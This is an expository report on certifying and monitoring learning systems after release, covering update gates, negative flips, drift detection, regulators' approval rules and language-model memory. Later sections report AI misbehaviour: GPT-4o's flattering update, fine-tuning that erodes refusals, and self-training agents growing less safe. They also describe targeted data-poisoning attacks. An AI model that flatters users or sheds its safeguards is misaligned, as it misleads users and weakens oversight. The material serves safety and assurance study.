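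In the brain-tumor trial, allowing each update a small loss in performance could have led to a much larger loss overall. AEGIS scored each model by how well its outlines overlapped with those of experts, with 1 for a perfect match, and required each candidate to do at least as well as the latest release. That release scored 0.742. The next five candidates scored 0.723, 0.714, 0.706, 0.707 and 0.698, and AEGIS rejected them all. Afdideh and colleagues found that with a tolerance above about 0.019, all five would have passed, because each would have been compared with the one approved just before it. The score would have fallen by 0.044 in total, more than twice that tolerance.

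In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated this creep under six approval policies. They scored each model on sensitivity, the share of sick patients detected, and specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared. An update was acceptable if neither score fell by more than five points and at least one rose. The two strictest policies compared each candidate with every version approved so far and limited the expected number of bad approvals. One of them also allowed more risk after each proven improvement.

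The table gives sensitivity, averaged over 50 runs.

| Approval policy | Proposals slowly get worse: final | Proposals improve and worsen in turn: final | Retraining on growing data: average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | Uninformative | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
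| Compare with all approved versions | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| The same, with more risk after improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

In the first scenario, each proposed update lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the score that fell alternated from one update to the next. Each update looked acceptable on its own, but two in a row lowered both scores by 1.25 points. The policy that compared each proposal only with the latest version approved about nine such updates and lost around seven points on each score.

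A fixed reference prevents this but doesn't protect later improvements. In the second scenario, the models improved well beyond the original and then got worse, and the policy that compared candidates only with the original lost much of the gain. A gate should therefore compare each candidate with both the original and the best version since.

The strict policies also depend on stable conditions. Feng and colleagues tested one of them on proposed updates that were worse on average but looked better at certain times. Its sensitivity was lower than that of never updating, both at the end of the run (63% against 77%) and over the whole run (69% against 71%). *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for approval rules that still limit errors when conditions shift.

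### Passing by luck

Suppose a useless update has a 5% chance of passing the gate. If a developer submits 20 of them and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The standard correction, dividing the allowance by the number of tests, keeps the total risk below 5% but makes it harder for good updates to pass.

Using the same test data repeatedly adds another problem. A developer learns a little about those particular examples from each result, and by keeping whatever passes will gradually fit the model to them. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who did this on purpose. The starting model was already the best possible, so all 50 proposed changes were useless or harmful. The gate used 100 test examples and allowed a 10% chance of error in each test. It approved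 at least one bad change in 75% of runs. By the end, its results indicated that the model's AUC, the chance of ranking a random sick patient above a random healthy one, had risen by at least 0.02, when it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

The remedy starts with telling the developer only whether each update passed. That limits what the developer can learn, but each later proposal may still depend on every earlier result. Fifteen updates therefore allow 2¹⁵ − 1, or 32,767, possible tests. If the total allowed risk of any bad approval is 10%, an equal split leaves each test about 0.0003%. Feng and colleagues use this allowance more efficiently by passing an approved update's share on to later tests and accounting for the similarity between successive models. All the corrected methods kept the risk of any bad approval at 10%. In a second simulation, with 800 test examples and mostly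 good updates, the standard correction approved an average of two of up to 15 updates, and the final AUC was 0.75. The best method approved an average of 5.5, and the final AUC was 0.80.

The best method requires the developer to specify in advance how the model will retrain. This suits a machine that learns by a fixed rule, because the rule can serve as the plan. But a car that updates every day would use up 15 tests in about two weeks. The release gate would then need fresh test data or a new allowance.

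### New errors on old cases

A candidate can raise the average score and still fail in situations that the old version handled. Researchers call each such case a negative flip. The failure rate changes by

new errors − corrected errors

so a gate that checks only the average can't tell an update that fixes 3% of cases and breaks 1% from one that fixes 12% and breaks 10%.

Negative flips occur even when an update doesn't improve the model. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting parameters. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of these differences were new errors, replacing one classifier with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of all images, or about one in 15 of those previously classified correctly.

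The rates can be much higher when a developer releases a new generation of a model. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared five pairs of small language models on six tests. Average accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but 2.6% to 55.2% of previously correct answers became wrong. The table shows one comparison for each pair.

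| Update | Test | Change in accuracy, points | Formerly right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School mathematics | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Basic programming | +2.2 | 10.1% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | Writing functions | +18.3 | 25.4% |
| Qwen2 to 2.5 | Multiple-choice knowledge | +8.2 | 27.4% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | Competition mathematics | +1.8 | 55.2% |

Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, especially on multiple-choice tests. These were also whole new releases, so a small learned update would probably break fewer cases. But *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) warns that classifiers are most likely to lose correct answers when an update adds new categories, as updates to lifelong learners often do. It also notes that the old model gave some of these answers with high confidence, so testers can't check only borderline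 cases.

Developers can train a new model to make fewer negative flips. Yan and colleagues penalized the new model for departing from the old model's outputs, with extra weight on examples the old model got right. On a standard image test, negative flips fell from 6.4% to 2.4% of all cases, while the error rate barely changed. Averaging the outputs of many networks reduced negative flips further, to 1.7%, but required about 15 times as many parameters.

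Keeping the old version for risky cases has helped less. Sheng and Lu tried sending the 10% of requests that looked riskiest back to the old model. In the best of three trials, this caught five of 17 negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. The other two trials showed no net gain because the old model got other requests wrong. Sheng and Lu chose the warning signals after seeing the results, so a real operator might do worse.

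A certifier should therefore ask for the result on each case as well as the average. The developer could also keep a list of critical cases, such as a cyclist crossing at night, and reject any candidate that fails a case the reference version passed.

### Monitoring after release

Passing the pre-release tests doesn't establish how a version will behave months later. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written largely by US Defense Department staff, describes learning after fielding as "internal drift". It recommends continued monitoring, periodic retesting and strict control over which version is running.

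Changes in the inputs are the easiest to detect, because a monitor can compare new inputs with earlier ones without needing the right answers. AEGIS compares the distributions of 34 patient features and combines the results into a drift score from 0 to 1. Afdideh and colleagues tested it on real data by comparing batches from one hospital with batches from another. A score of 0.30 counted as minor drift.

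| Patients per batch | Average score, same hospital | Average score, other hospital | Other-hospital batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.001 | 0.039 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.153 | 0% |
| 200 | 0.001 | 0.266 | 11% |
| 500 | 0.001 | 0.396 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.538 | 100% |

The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 same-hospital batches of each size, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3% per batch. The score also rose with batch size, even though the difference between the hospitals stayed the same, so a threshold means little unless the batch size is stated. A small hospital might need months to collect a batch of 500 patients.

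Input monitoring also misses cases where the inputs look familiar but the right answer has changed. If a city reverses the priority at a junction, the camera images hardly change. To catch this, the operator needs labels, which can be late or missing. Feng and colleagues give the example of a blood test for cancer whose makers judge it by diagnoses made within 30 months. A test that updated daily would go through about 900 versions before the first full set of results arrived. Some labels never arrive because a positive test changes what doctors and patients do next.

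Operators can watch substitutes in the meantime, such as driver takeovers or interventions by a runtime guard. The model's own confidence is a weak substitute. Sheng and Lu found that the new model's confidence picked out negative flips fairly well among multiple-choice questions that the old model had answered correctly, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.85. But in use, nobody knows which questions the old model answered correctly. Across all the questions, the AUCs fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

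Even with immediate labels, an operator has to trade false alarms against delay in detecting a bad update. Suppose the fleet of 1,000 cars normally has ten failures a day and a bad update doubles that to 20. If the alarm sounds at 16 failures in one day, chance alone will set it off about 18 times a year, and it will catch the bad update after 1.2 days on average. If it sounds at 21, false alarms drop to about one every 21 months, but the average delay rises to 2.3 days, during which the bad update causes about 11 more failures than it would with the lower threshold. A car that learns separately can't use this method, because it needs almost three years to make as many drives as the fleet makes in a day.

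### When to freeze, roll back or withdraw

An alarm is useful only if the operator has already decided how to respond. Freezing the current version makes sense when the learning process looks unreliable, for example when several candidates in a row fail the gate, labels stop arriving, or a guard intervenes more often than the certifier assumed. Rolling back is better when the current version has become worse than an earlier one. To roll back, the operator needs the earlier version's complete file and evidence that it still works in current conditions.

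Restoring the model doesn't remove the data that spoiled it. In the last step of the sepsis trial, Afdideh and colleagues deliberately fed in 25,000 corrupted records. The candidate's sensitivity fell to 42.8%, and AEGIS rejected it. But the trial software added every batch to the training data regardless, although in the design, experts review batches first. Corrupted records then made up about half the training data and could spoil the next candidate too. A rollback should therefore quarantine the suspect data as well.

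The alarm also fired at that step, because the version already in use did badly on the same batch. If such an alarm is correct, the operator has no good version to run, so neither freezing nor rolling back will help. A car would have to stop or hand over to a driver, and a hospital would have to return to its ordinary procedures. The assurance case should include this fallback from the start.

An alarm can also fail without anyone noticing. *R-BED* calls for independent tests of the monitors themselves. For a car, a tester could replay recordings of known failures and check whether the alarm sounds in time.

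### Manipulated experience

A system that learns from the public can learn from people who want it to fail. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and users soon got it to post racist and abusive messages. The company took it offline within a day and blamed a coordinated attack. Tay posted some of the worst messages because users told it to repeat their words, so it is unclear how much of the behavior it had learned. Whether learned or repeated, material from users reached the public with too little checking.

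An attack that affects only a few cases could pass an ordinary gate. Suppose 20 of the 4,000 cases in a driving system's test set show wheelchair users. An attacker who taught the system to get all 20 wrong would lower its accuracy by at most half a percentage point, well within a 1.5-point allowance. Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring based on overall scores, including their own, may miss such attacks. A separate minimum score for the wheelchair cases would catch this one, although even 20 correct answers would rule out only failure rates above about 14%.

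One suggestion is to keep older approved versions running silently and compare their answers with the current version's. A sudden rise in disagreement about one group of people could reveal an attack before the overall score changes. Nobody has yet tested this in AEGIS. A patient attacker might spread the change over many updates, so at least one of the older versions should date from before the system began learning in public.

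Developers can also limit how much experience any one source supplies. If no car may contribute more than 0.1% of the training examples, an attacker needs at least 50 cars to control 5% of the examples. The fixed test set should come from somewhere the attacker can't reach. Labels need protection too, because false labels can make a good model appear to fail and lead the operator to withdraw it.

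### The delay that a gate restores

Holding updates for approval brings back part of the weeks-long wait that L2M's researchers wanted to remove. The last column of the table of approval policies covers the case where the simulated developer kept retraining on more data and most updates were good. In that case, approving every update gave an average sensitivity of 92.2%, compared with 82.5% under the strict policies. All the policies that allowed updates ended at about 95%, so the lower average came from patients treated with older versions before better ones were approved.

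The length of the wait depends mainly on how many machines share the evidence and how rare a failure the test must rule out. The fleet of 1,000 cars can complete 3,000 silent drives in a morning and a three-day trial on 100 cars within the same week, much faster than the cycle HRL called unacceptable. A single vehicle would need 300 days for the silent drives alone, which is a serious problem for the on-board learning that SRI wanted for military systems. Even the whole fleet would need 300 days per update to rule out one failure in a million drives. For failures that rare, a gate has to rely on a runtime guard or on proofs that cover many updates at once.

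Some changes can take effect before full testing. For example, a car that meets an unfamiliar kind of ice can slow down or hand over to its driver at once, while the learned way of driving on ice goes through testing before release. This answers much of HRL's complaint that a fleet repeats a known mistake for weeks.

There is little evidence of how well such gates work in real use. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, audit and release controls and found that many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic conditions. Feng and colleagues doubt that an automatic gate can control errors indefinitely and still approve good updates quickly. They suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to the gate.

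## Getting approval from regulators and defense authorities

A maker can use a gate to decide whether to release an update, but someone outside the company has to judge whether the gate is good enough. For medical devices, US law now allows something close to the mix of expert reviews and automatic gating that Feng and colleagues suggested. Aircraft and weapons authorities mostly want to examine or retest each changed version.

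### Medical devices: approving a change before it exists

Makers of most moderate- and high-risk medical devices need authorization from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling them. Normally, any later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness requires another submission. In December 2022, Congress allowed makers to submit a predetermined change control plan instead, which sets out future changes and how they will test each one. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, changes that follow the plan need no new submission.

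The law is binding but leaves the details to nonbinding guidance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends a plan with three parts, and the agency now lists a final version dated August 2025.

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. It states how often changes will happen, whether software or people will make them, and whether every device will get the same change.
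2. The modification protocol covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against fixed pass marks, and release and monitor the update.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

In effect, the FDA approves the current parameters θ₀ together with a test and a pass mark. The maker may install new parameters θ₁ that the agency has never seen, as long as they result from a listed change and pass the test.

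The FDA's hypothetical examples show why both conditions matter. In one, the maker of an intensive care monitor plans to retrain its model to give fewer false alarms while still detecting when patients become unstable. The maker can release the new model if it passes the agreed test. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the maker can't add that use to the label without a new submission, because the plan contains no test for it. In another example, the maker of ventilator software carries out a planned change but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so that change also needs a new submission.

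The monitor example is more awkward for lifelong learning because L2M's researchers hoped their systems would develop abilities nobody had planned for.

Changing the plan generally requires a new review too. Otherwise, a maker could lower the pass mark whenever an update failed. If a maker departs from its plan, its device can count as adulterated and misbranded under the law, and the FDA can seize such devices.

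The law also guards against gradual decline from one product to the next. Many devices reach the US market after their makers show they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device has a change control plan, makers must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorized before any changes under the plan. That version serves the same purpose as the fixed reference in an update gate, although a changed version also becomes eligible for comparison once the FDA clears it in a later submission.

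Other countries are taking a similar approach. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, whose principles have nearly the same three parts. They limit planned changes to the device's original intended use, and IMDRF warns that some countries may not accept such plans. A manufacturer that sells in several countries might therefore have to keep an old version running in some of them.

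### An update to a lung diagnosis system

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyzes chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorized it in 2024 with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), co-written by IMVARIA staff, describes an update under that plan.

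Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and it reverts to version 1 when the lung measurement is missing. The plan required version 2 to meet the original minimums, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. The maker also had to show that neither score had fallen by ten percentage points or more. Both versions were tested on data from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

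| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed. The two versions agreed on 290 patients, and the published rates imply that version 2 corrected eight of version 1's errors and made two new ones. A certifier would want to examine those two cases, even though the average improved.

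The ten-point allowance applied to the bottom of the interval, so it was less generous than it seems for a system that finds 41% of cases. If version 2 had found three fewer patients than version 1 instead of three more, it would probably still have passed this comparison. It might then have failed the 30% minimum, so the plan was right to include both tests.

The study behind the original authorization used the same 300 patients. Reusing them allows a direct comparison, but doing so over many updates would fit the model to its own test. There has been only one update since 2024, so this is not yet a concern.

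### Whether an approved device may learn continuously

Fibresolve is a frozen system with periodic updates. The FDA guidance also covers "continuous learning" devices, whose software changes the model automatically. The agency says it will consider plans for these devices, and that setting boundaries on what automatic updates can do may help. Two such boundaries would be a certified box of parameter values and a runtime guard on the device's outputs.

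Makers have hardly used this freedom. Afdideh and colleagues count more than 1,500 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by June 2026 and describe marketed devices as generally locked. There seems to be no public example of an authorized device whose model retrains itself on patient data and uses the result without a further check. Some insulin pumps adapt to their wearers, but they use a fixed formula to adjust a few numbers within set limits. Such a pump is much easier to test than a neural network that can change a million parameters.

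The FDA may eventually loosen its approach for generative AI. A discussion paper that FDA (2026) announced on August 18 raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The questions about monitoring include how to handle devices that learn in use, according to a law firm's summary, Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper changes no policy.

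Under current quality rules, a design change triggers a new round of verification after release. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that there is no obvious moment to start one when a model changes all the time or its performance drifts without any deliberate change. Lenz thinks change control plans could help but that the FDA may also have to revise the rules.

### The European Union's AI Act

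The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals directly with high-risk systems that continue to learn. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must prepare technical documentation and put the system through a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements. An outside body does the assessment for some products, and the provider may do it for others.

Under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a system requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, Article 43(4) says a change is not substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation.

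The Act treats a system that ranks job applicants, for example, as high-risk. If the provider documented that the system will adjust the weight it gives to work experience every month, within a stated range and with a stated minimum accuracy, those adjustments would need no new assessment. If the system started to predict how long applicants would stay in the job, and the employer used the prediction, the system's purpose would have changed and the provider would need a new assessment.

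Article 15 also requires the provider to eliminate the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible. For example, the ranking system might learn from recruiters' decisions about whom to interview. Recruiters mostly interview the people it ranks highly, so the system gets little evidence of its mistakes about the others, and an early bias can grow. The provider could have recruiters interview a few randomly chosen low-ranked applicants to supply that evidence. The FDA's change control rules have no equally direct provision on feedback loops, although its questions about data and bias partly address them.

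However, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how much detail a provider must give about predetermined changes. A provider might describe a range for every parameter, or write only that the system will keep improving. Until regulators or courts settle the point, a careful provider will probably write something close to an FDA plan. Medical device makers must also satisfy the EU's separate device regulation, and as of October 2026 Afdideh and colleagues found no EU instrument equivalent to the FDA's pathway.

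The timetable has been in dispute as well. The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these duties to uses such as hiring from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. A maker should confirm which dates apply to its product before planning a submission.

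The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and it mostly leaves aircraft, including drones, to aviation law.

### Aviation: "learned" and "learning" systems

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguished two kinds of AI in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety. "Learned" AI finishes training before approval and then stays fixed, while "learning" AI keeps changing in operation. The FAA plans to treat the two separately and to start with learned AI, because engineers can test and track a fixed version with methods close to the existing ones.

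The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) took much the same position in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. The guidance covers models that developers train offline and freeze before approval, and leaves learning in operation for later. SAE International and the European body EUROCAE jointly drafted ARP6983/ED-324, the industry standard that regulators on both sides of the Atlantic have been waiting for. It also covers only models that do not change in flight.

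These documents give a maker no accepted way to show that a system that learns in flight meets the rules. None of them bans learning in flight, but the effect in practice is nearly the same. NASA's F-15 learned in flight, but it was a research aircraft.

The caution follows from how aviation regulators approve software. Engineers trace each requirement through the design to the code and then to a test, and they control every version. Machine learning already makes this tracing difficult, because nobody can identify the parameters that implement a requirement such as "detect another aircraft". If the parameters also change between flights, the aircraft is no longer running the version that the engineers traced.

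### US defense: testing again after every change

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It applies to weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and to some less autonomous ones. Senior officials must approve most fully autonomous designs twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The developer has to show, among other things, that the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions and that people can understand and control it.

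The directive allows a system to change after its first operational tests, but the system must be tested again after any change, including one caused by machine learning. Testers first run regression tests to make sure that critical safety features still work. They then look for new operating states, or modes of behavior, and test those as well. A version may also need a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets or environment differ substantially from what senior officials approved.

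This rule is sensible for a gated system but hard to apply to a weapon that learns continuously, because the directive sets no threshold below which a change needs no test. Read literally, it would require a thousand tests for a system that updates its parameters a thousand times in one flight.

The department's newer test documents, a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems from December 2024 and a guidebook on developmental testing from February 2025, treat testing as continuing throughout a system's life. Kapusta and colleagues propose a framework that goes further. A program would write an assurance plan before fielding, and the system would count as assured only while someone carried out the monitoring and retesting in that plan. Retesting could happen on a schedule or after a triggering event. The framework isn't binding, but it would suit a learning system better than a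 single approval.

### One drone, two approvals

Suppose a company builds a delivery drone that learns to recognize new obstacles. To fly parcels over houses in the United States, the company needs a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of an aircraft design. It submits the design, a frozen version of the obstacle detector, test results and proposed operating limits, and the FAA approves that version.

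A month later, one drone nearly hits a thin cable hanging from a construction crane. The company collects images of such cables, trains a new detector and tests it. Under FAA rules, a design change is minor only if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, operating characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. A new obstacle detector would almost certainly be a major change, so the FAA would have to approve it before the fleet could use it. If the drone had retrained its own detector in the air, its design would have been unapproved from the first update.

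The company can still add the crane's position to the drones' existing map on the day of the near miss and keep them 50 meters away from it. The approved design includes the rule for avoiding mapped obstacles, so new map data should not count as a design change. This protects every drone near that crane, but it does not enable them to recognize other cranes.

If the Army bought the same aircraft, added an explosive charge and let it find and attack vehicles without further instruction, Directive 3000.09 would apply. Senior officials would review the weapon before development and again before fielding, and testers would try it in realistic conditions. The aircraft would encounter the cable only after these reviews and tests.

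The Army can retrain the detector without going to an outside regulator, but it has to repeat the regression tests. These must show, for instance, that an operator can still call off an attack. If the drone has learned to stop and hover beside a cable, testers also have to examine that behavior, which may be a new operating state. A hovering drone is an easier target and might stay armed over friendly troops.

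If the obstacle detector shares a network with the target recognizer, learning about cables could change which vehicles the drone attacks, and testers would have to repeat the targeting tests. Keeping the target recognizer separate and frozen makes each obstacle update much easier to approve. The same separation would help the civil drone if, for example, it used a second network to find safe landing places.

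If the Army's drone carried no explosive charge, the directive would not apply to it, and the Army's own airworthiness and safety offices would decide how much retesting a new detector needs.

So neither authority is likely to accept a drone that uses each lesson immediately. The Army can move faster than the civil company, which has to wait for an independent regulator, because the Army both buys and approves the drone. When there is an urgent military need, the reviewing officials can also ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. A waiver is convenient in wartime, but it removes a check when people are under the most pressure to skip tests.

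### What each authority is willing to approve

| Authority | Planned changes | Learning that takes effect at once | What sends the system back |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, medical devices | Approved in advance with the device | Possible in principle, within set boundaries | A significant change outside the plan, or a change to the plan |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Exempt if documented in the first assessment | Allowed if the changes are predetermined and feedback loops are under control | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or one that alters the purpose |
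| FAA and EASA, aircraft | Approved version by version | No accepted method yet | A change that appreciably affects airworthiness |
| US Defense Department, autonomous weapons | Tested again after each change | Not banned, but each change needs testing | New operating states, or substantially different algorithms, missions or targets |

The FDA and the EU accept a description of a future change if it comes with a way to check the result, while the aviation agencies want the finished version. This is probably partly because errors are harder to catch in flight. A doctor who doubts Fibresolve's result can order a biopsy, but a flight control system may have only a second or two to recover from an error, with no one to overrule it.

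The rules of all four authorities are least suited to changes that nobody foresaw, which are also the cases that most need learning in use. The developer can't list such a change in a plan, and no regulator can judge in advance whether a test for it would be adequate.

A maker could try to narrow the gap by describing a family of changes instead of a single one. The drone company might propose that its detector be allowed to learn to detect any stationary obstacle more than two centimeters wide in daylight, if each new version still detects all the old obstacles and passes a test on 50 kinds of object it has never been trained on. The test would measure how well the learning process handles unfamiliar objects. A regulator's decision should depend on how closely those 50 kinds of object resemble the ones the drone will meet, which nobody can know for the strangest obstacles.

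### Too strict or too lax

Critics who find the rules too strict point first to cost. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that makers often sell devices with static models because reassessment in the EU involves so much paperwork and expense, although adaptation could compensate for changes in patients or equipment. The reform would add change control plans to EU device law. According to the paper, these plans would help only with changes a maker can anticipate at submission, and makers of innovative devices often cannot do so.

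In defense, the complaint is that acquisition is too slow. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, contrast acquisition cycles of 10 to 20 years with AI models that may need updating within hours. They cite the war in Ukraine, where the ability to revise software quickly has affected battlefield results within months. They propose incremental certification, in which authorities recheck only what a change affects, and hope to see it demonstrated between 2027 and 2029. This would work well for the drone with a separate target recognizer, but less well for a single large network, because nobody can say in advance what a learned change affects.

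In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce similarly warns the FDA that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The agency received more than 500 comments on its discussion paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the commenters disagreed widely.

Some people think the authorities already trust makers too much. Under a change control plan, the maker runs the tests, judges the results and keeps the records. The FDA does not intend to re-review changes that followed the plan, even if the maker later resubmits the device for another reason. This is reasonable if the test is well designed. But the plan has all the weaknesses of update gates, including updates that pass by luck and new errors hidden by a better average, and the regulator may not see the individual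 results.

Monitoring after release is meant to catch problems that the tests miss. But Afdideh and colleagues cite a review by Babic and colleagues of 943 adverse event reports on 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023, which found the FDA's reporting system insufficient for judging whether such devices were safe and effective. Doctors and manufacturers report individual events, so the system can miss a gradual fall in accuracy. If a model goes from missing 10% of tumors to missing 14%, no single case looks unusual.

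This is a serious problem for the trade proposed in the FDA's discussion paper, which accepts more uncertainty before sale in exchange for monitoring afterwards. The trade makes sense only if the monitoring works. Lenz notes that the agency has offered similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. That reluctance seems justified until manufacturers have to report regular test scores as well as accidents.

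Another proposal would limit what a learning system may do instead of deciding once whether it may operate. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a scheme from the robotics certification company Wybe Labs, rates a robot's autonomy from 0 to 5. A frozen robot, or one with gated updates, could reach level 4. A robot that learns on site could reach only level 3, and one that learns from a whole fleet only level 2, unless someone gates its updates at each site. Each permission would cover one robot doing one kind of task at one site, and the robot would automatically drop a level if it stopped meeting the conditions.

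The idea of limiting a robot's autonomy in exchange for letting it learn is attractive because it gives makers a reason to add a gate, but the proposed evidence is weaker. To earn level 3 in a setting such as a care home, a robot would need 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in total. Even with none, by the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the limit. It would take about 1,200 hours without an intervention to show that the rate is within the limit, and a robot that learns on site would keep changing during that time. Eide and Holt describe their thresholds as proposals that need testing.

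## Assuring language models and agents that keep learning

L2M's robots learned by changing their parameters, but a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can learn after release with its parameters fixed. Suppose a user tells a chatbot in March that they are allergic to penicillin. The software saves a note and adds it to the user's question about antibiotics in June. The note changes the model's answer, although the parameters are the same as in March.

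### How language models learn after release

Agents are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. In *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents* (2025), Zheng, Shi and colleagues divide agents' memory into working, episodic, semantic and parametric memory, the last of which is held in the model's weights. They noted in January 2025 that most agents were still static. That has since changed, though mostly through updates outside the weights.

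Stored memories are the most common way for language models to keep learning after release. ChatGPT has kept notes on its users since 2024 and has been able to draw on their past conversations since April 2025. Anthropic extended memory to more users of its chatbot Claude in October 2025. In its announcement, which gave no figures, the company said it had tested whether memory could reinforce harmful patterns in conversation or help people get around safeguards, and had adjusted the feature as a result.

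Agents can also write instructions and tools for their own later use. Anthropic's Skills, introduced the same month, are folders of instructions and scripts that Claude loads when a task needs them, and Claude can help write them. Anthropic advised users to install skills only from sources they trust and to read any others before installing them, which leaves much of the checking to the user.

Some companies retrain a shared model on what their users do. Cursor, a code editor, uses such a model to suggest a programmer's next edit. In September 2025 its maker said it was releasing new versions of the model throughout the day, and reported that programmers accepted a new version's suggestions 28% more often. The acceptance rate measures how useful the suggestions are, not how secure, since a programmer in a hurry may well accept an insecure line of code.

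Finally, customers can fine-tune a released model, or train it further on their own data. OpenAI began allowing this for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023 and screened the training data with its moderation software. Some agents also train themselves on tasks they make up, but these seem to be mostly research systems. As far as companies have disclosed, the weights of the leading chatbots still change only when the company releases an update, while their memories and instructions can change every day.

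### A property without a task score

L2M's tests could measure forgetting because every task had a score. In a language model, the property at risk is often a refusal, such as declining to write a virus, or a value, such as honesty. Users don't practice these as tasks, and an agent can lose them while its scores improve on all the tasks it does practice.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter users and agree with them too readily. Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later said the update had done well in its standard tests and in trials with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured flattery. The company began to withdraw the update within days.

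A simulator detects collisions automatically, but someone has to decide whether a language model's answer is safe, and researchers usually use a second language model to judge each response. If the judge's developer updates it, the scores can change even though the tested system has not, so researchers need to use the same version of the judge for all the results they compare.

Memory raises a further difficulty. With stored experience, the system's output becomes

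f(x, M(x); θ)

where M(x) is whatever the software retrieves from memory for input x. Comparing the installed weights θ with the tested ones now proves little, because M may have changed completely. Methods that confine the weights to a proven region, or to the rounding cells of In-Cell Learning, don't help for the same reason. Each user also has a different M, so a million users are in effect running a million versions, and their safety records can't simply be pooled.

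### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Shortly before releasing a language model, developers train it to refuse dangerous requests, but later training can undo this. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary collections of instructions and answers, then gave it 330 harmful requests. The share it complied with rose from about 5% to over 30%. For Llama 2, an open model, the share rose from under 1% to between 16% and 19%. One likely cause is catastrophic forgetting, since the new data contained helpful answers and hardly any refusals. Mixing safety examples into the new data, a form of replay, reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

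An agent can also make itself less safe through its own training. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found that every model they tested became less safe after training on coding problems it had written itself, a method called Absolute Zero. They also repeated the training on two models with 7 billion parameters for 200 steps and measured safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually throughout, so there was no single bad update that a gate could have caught.

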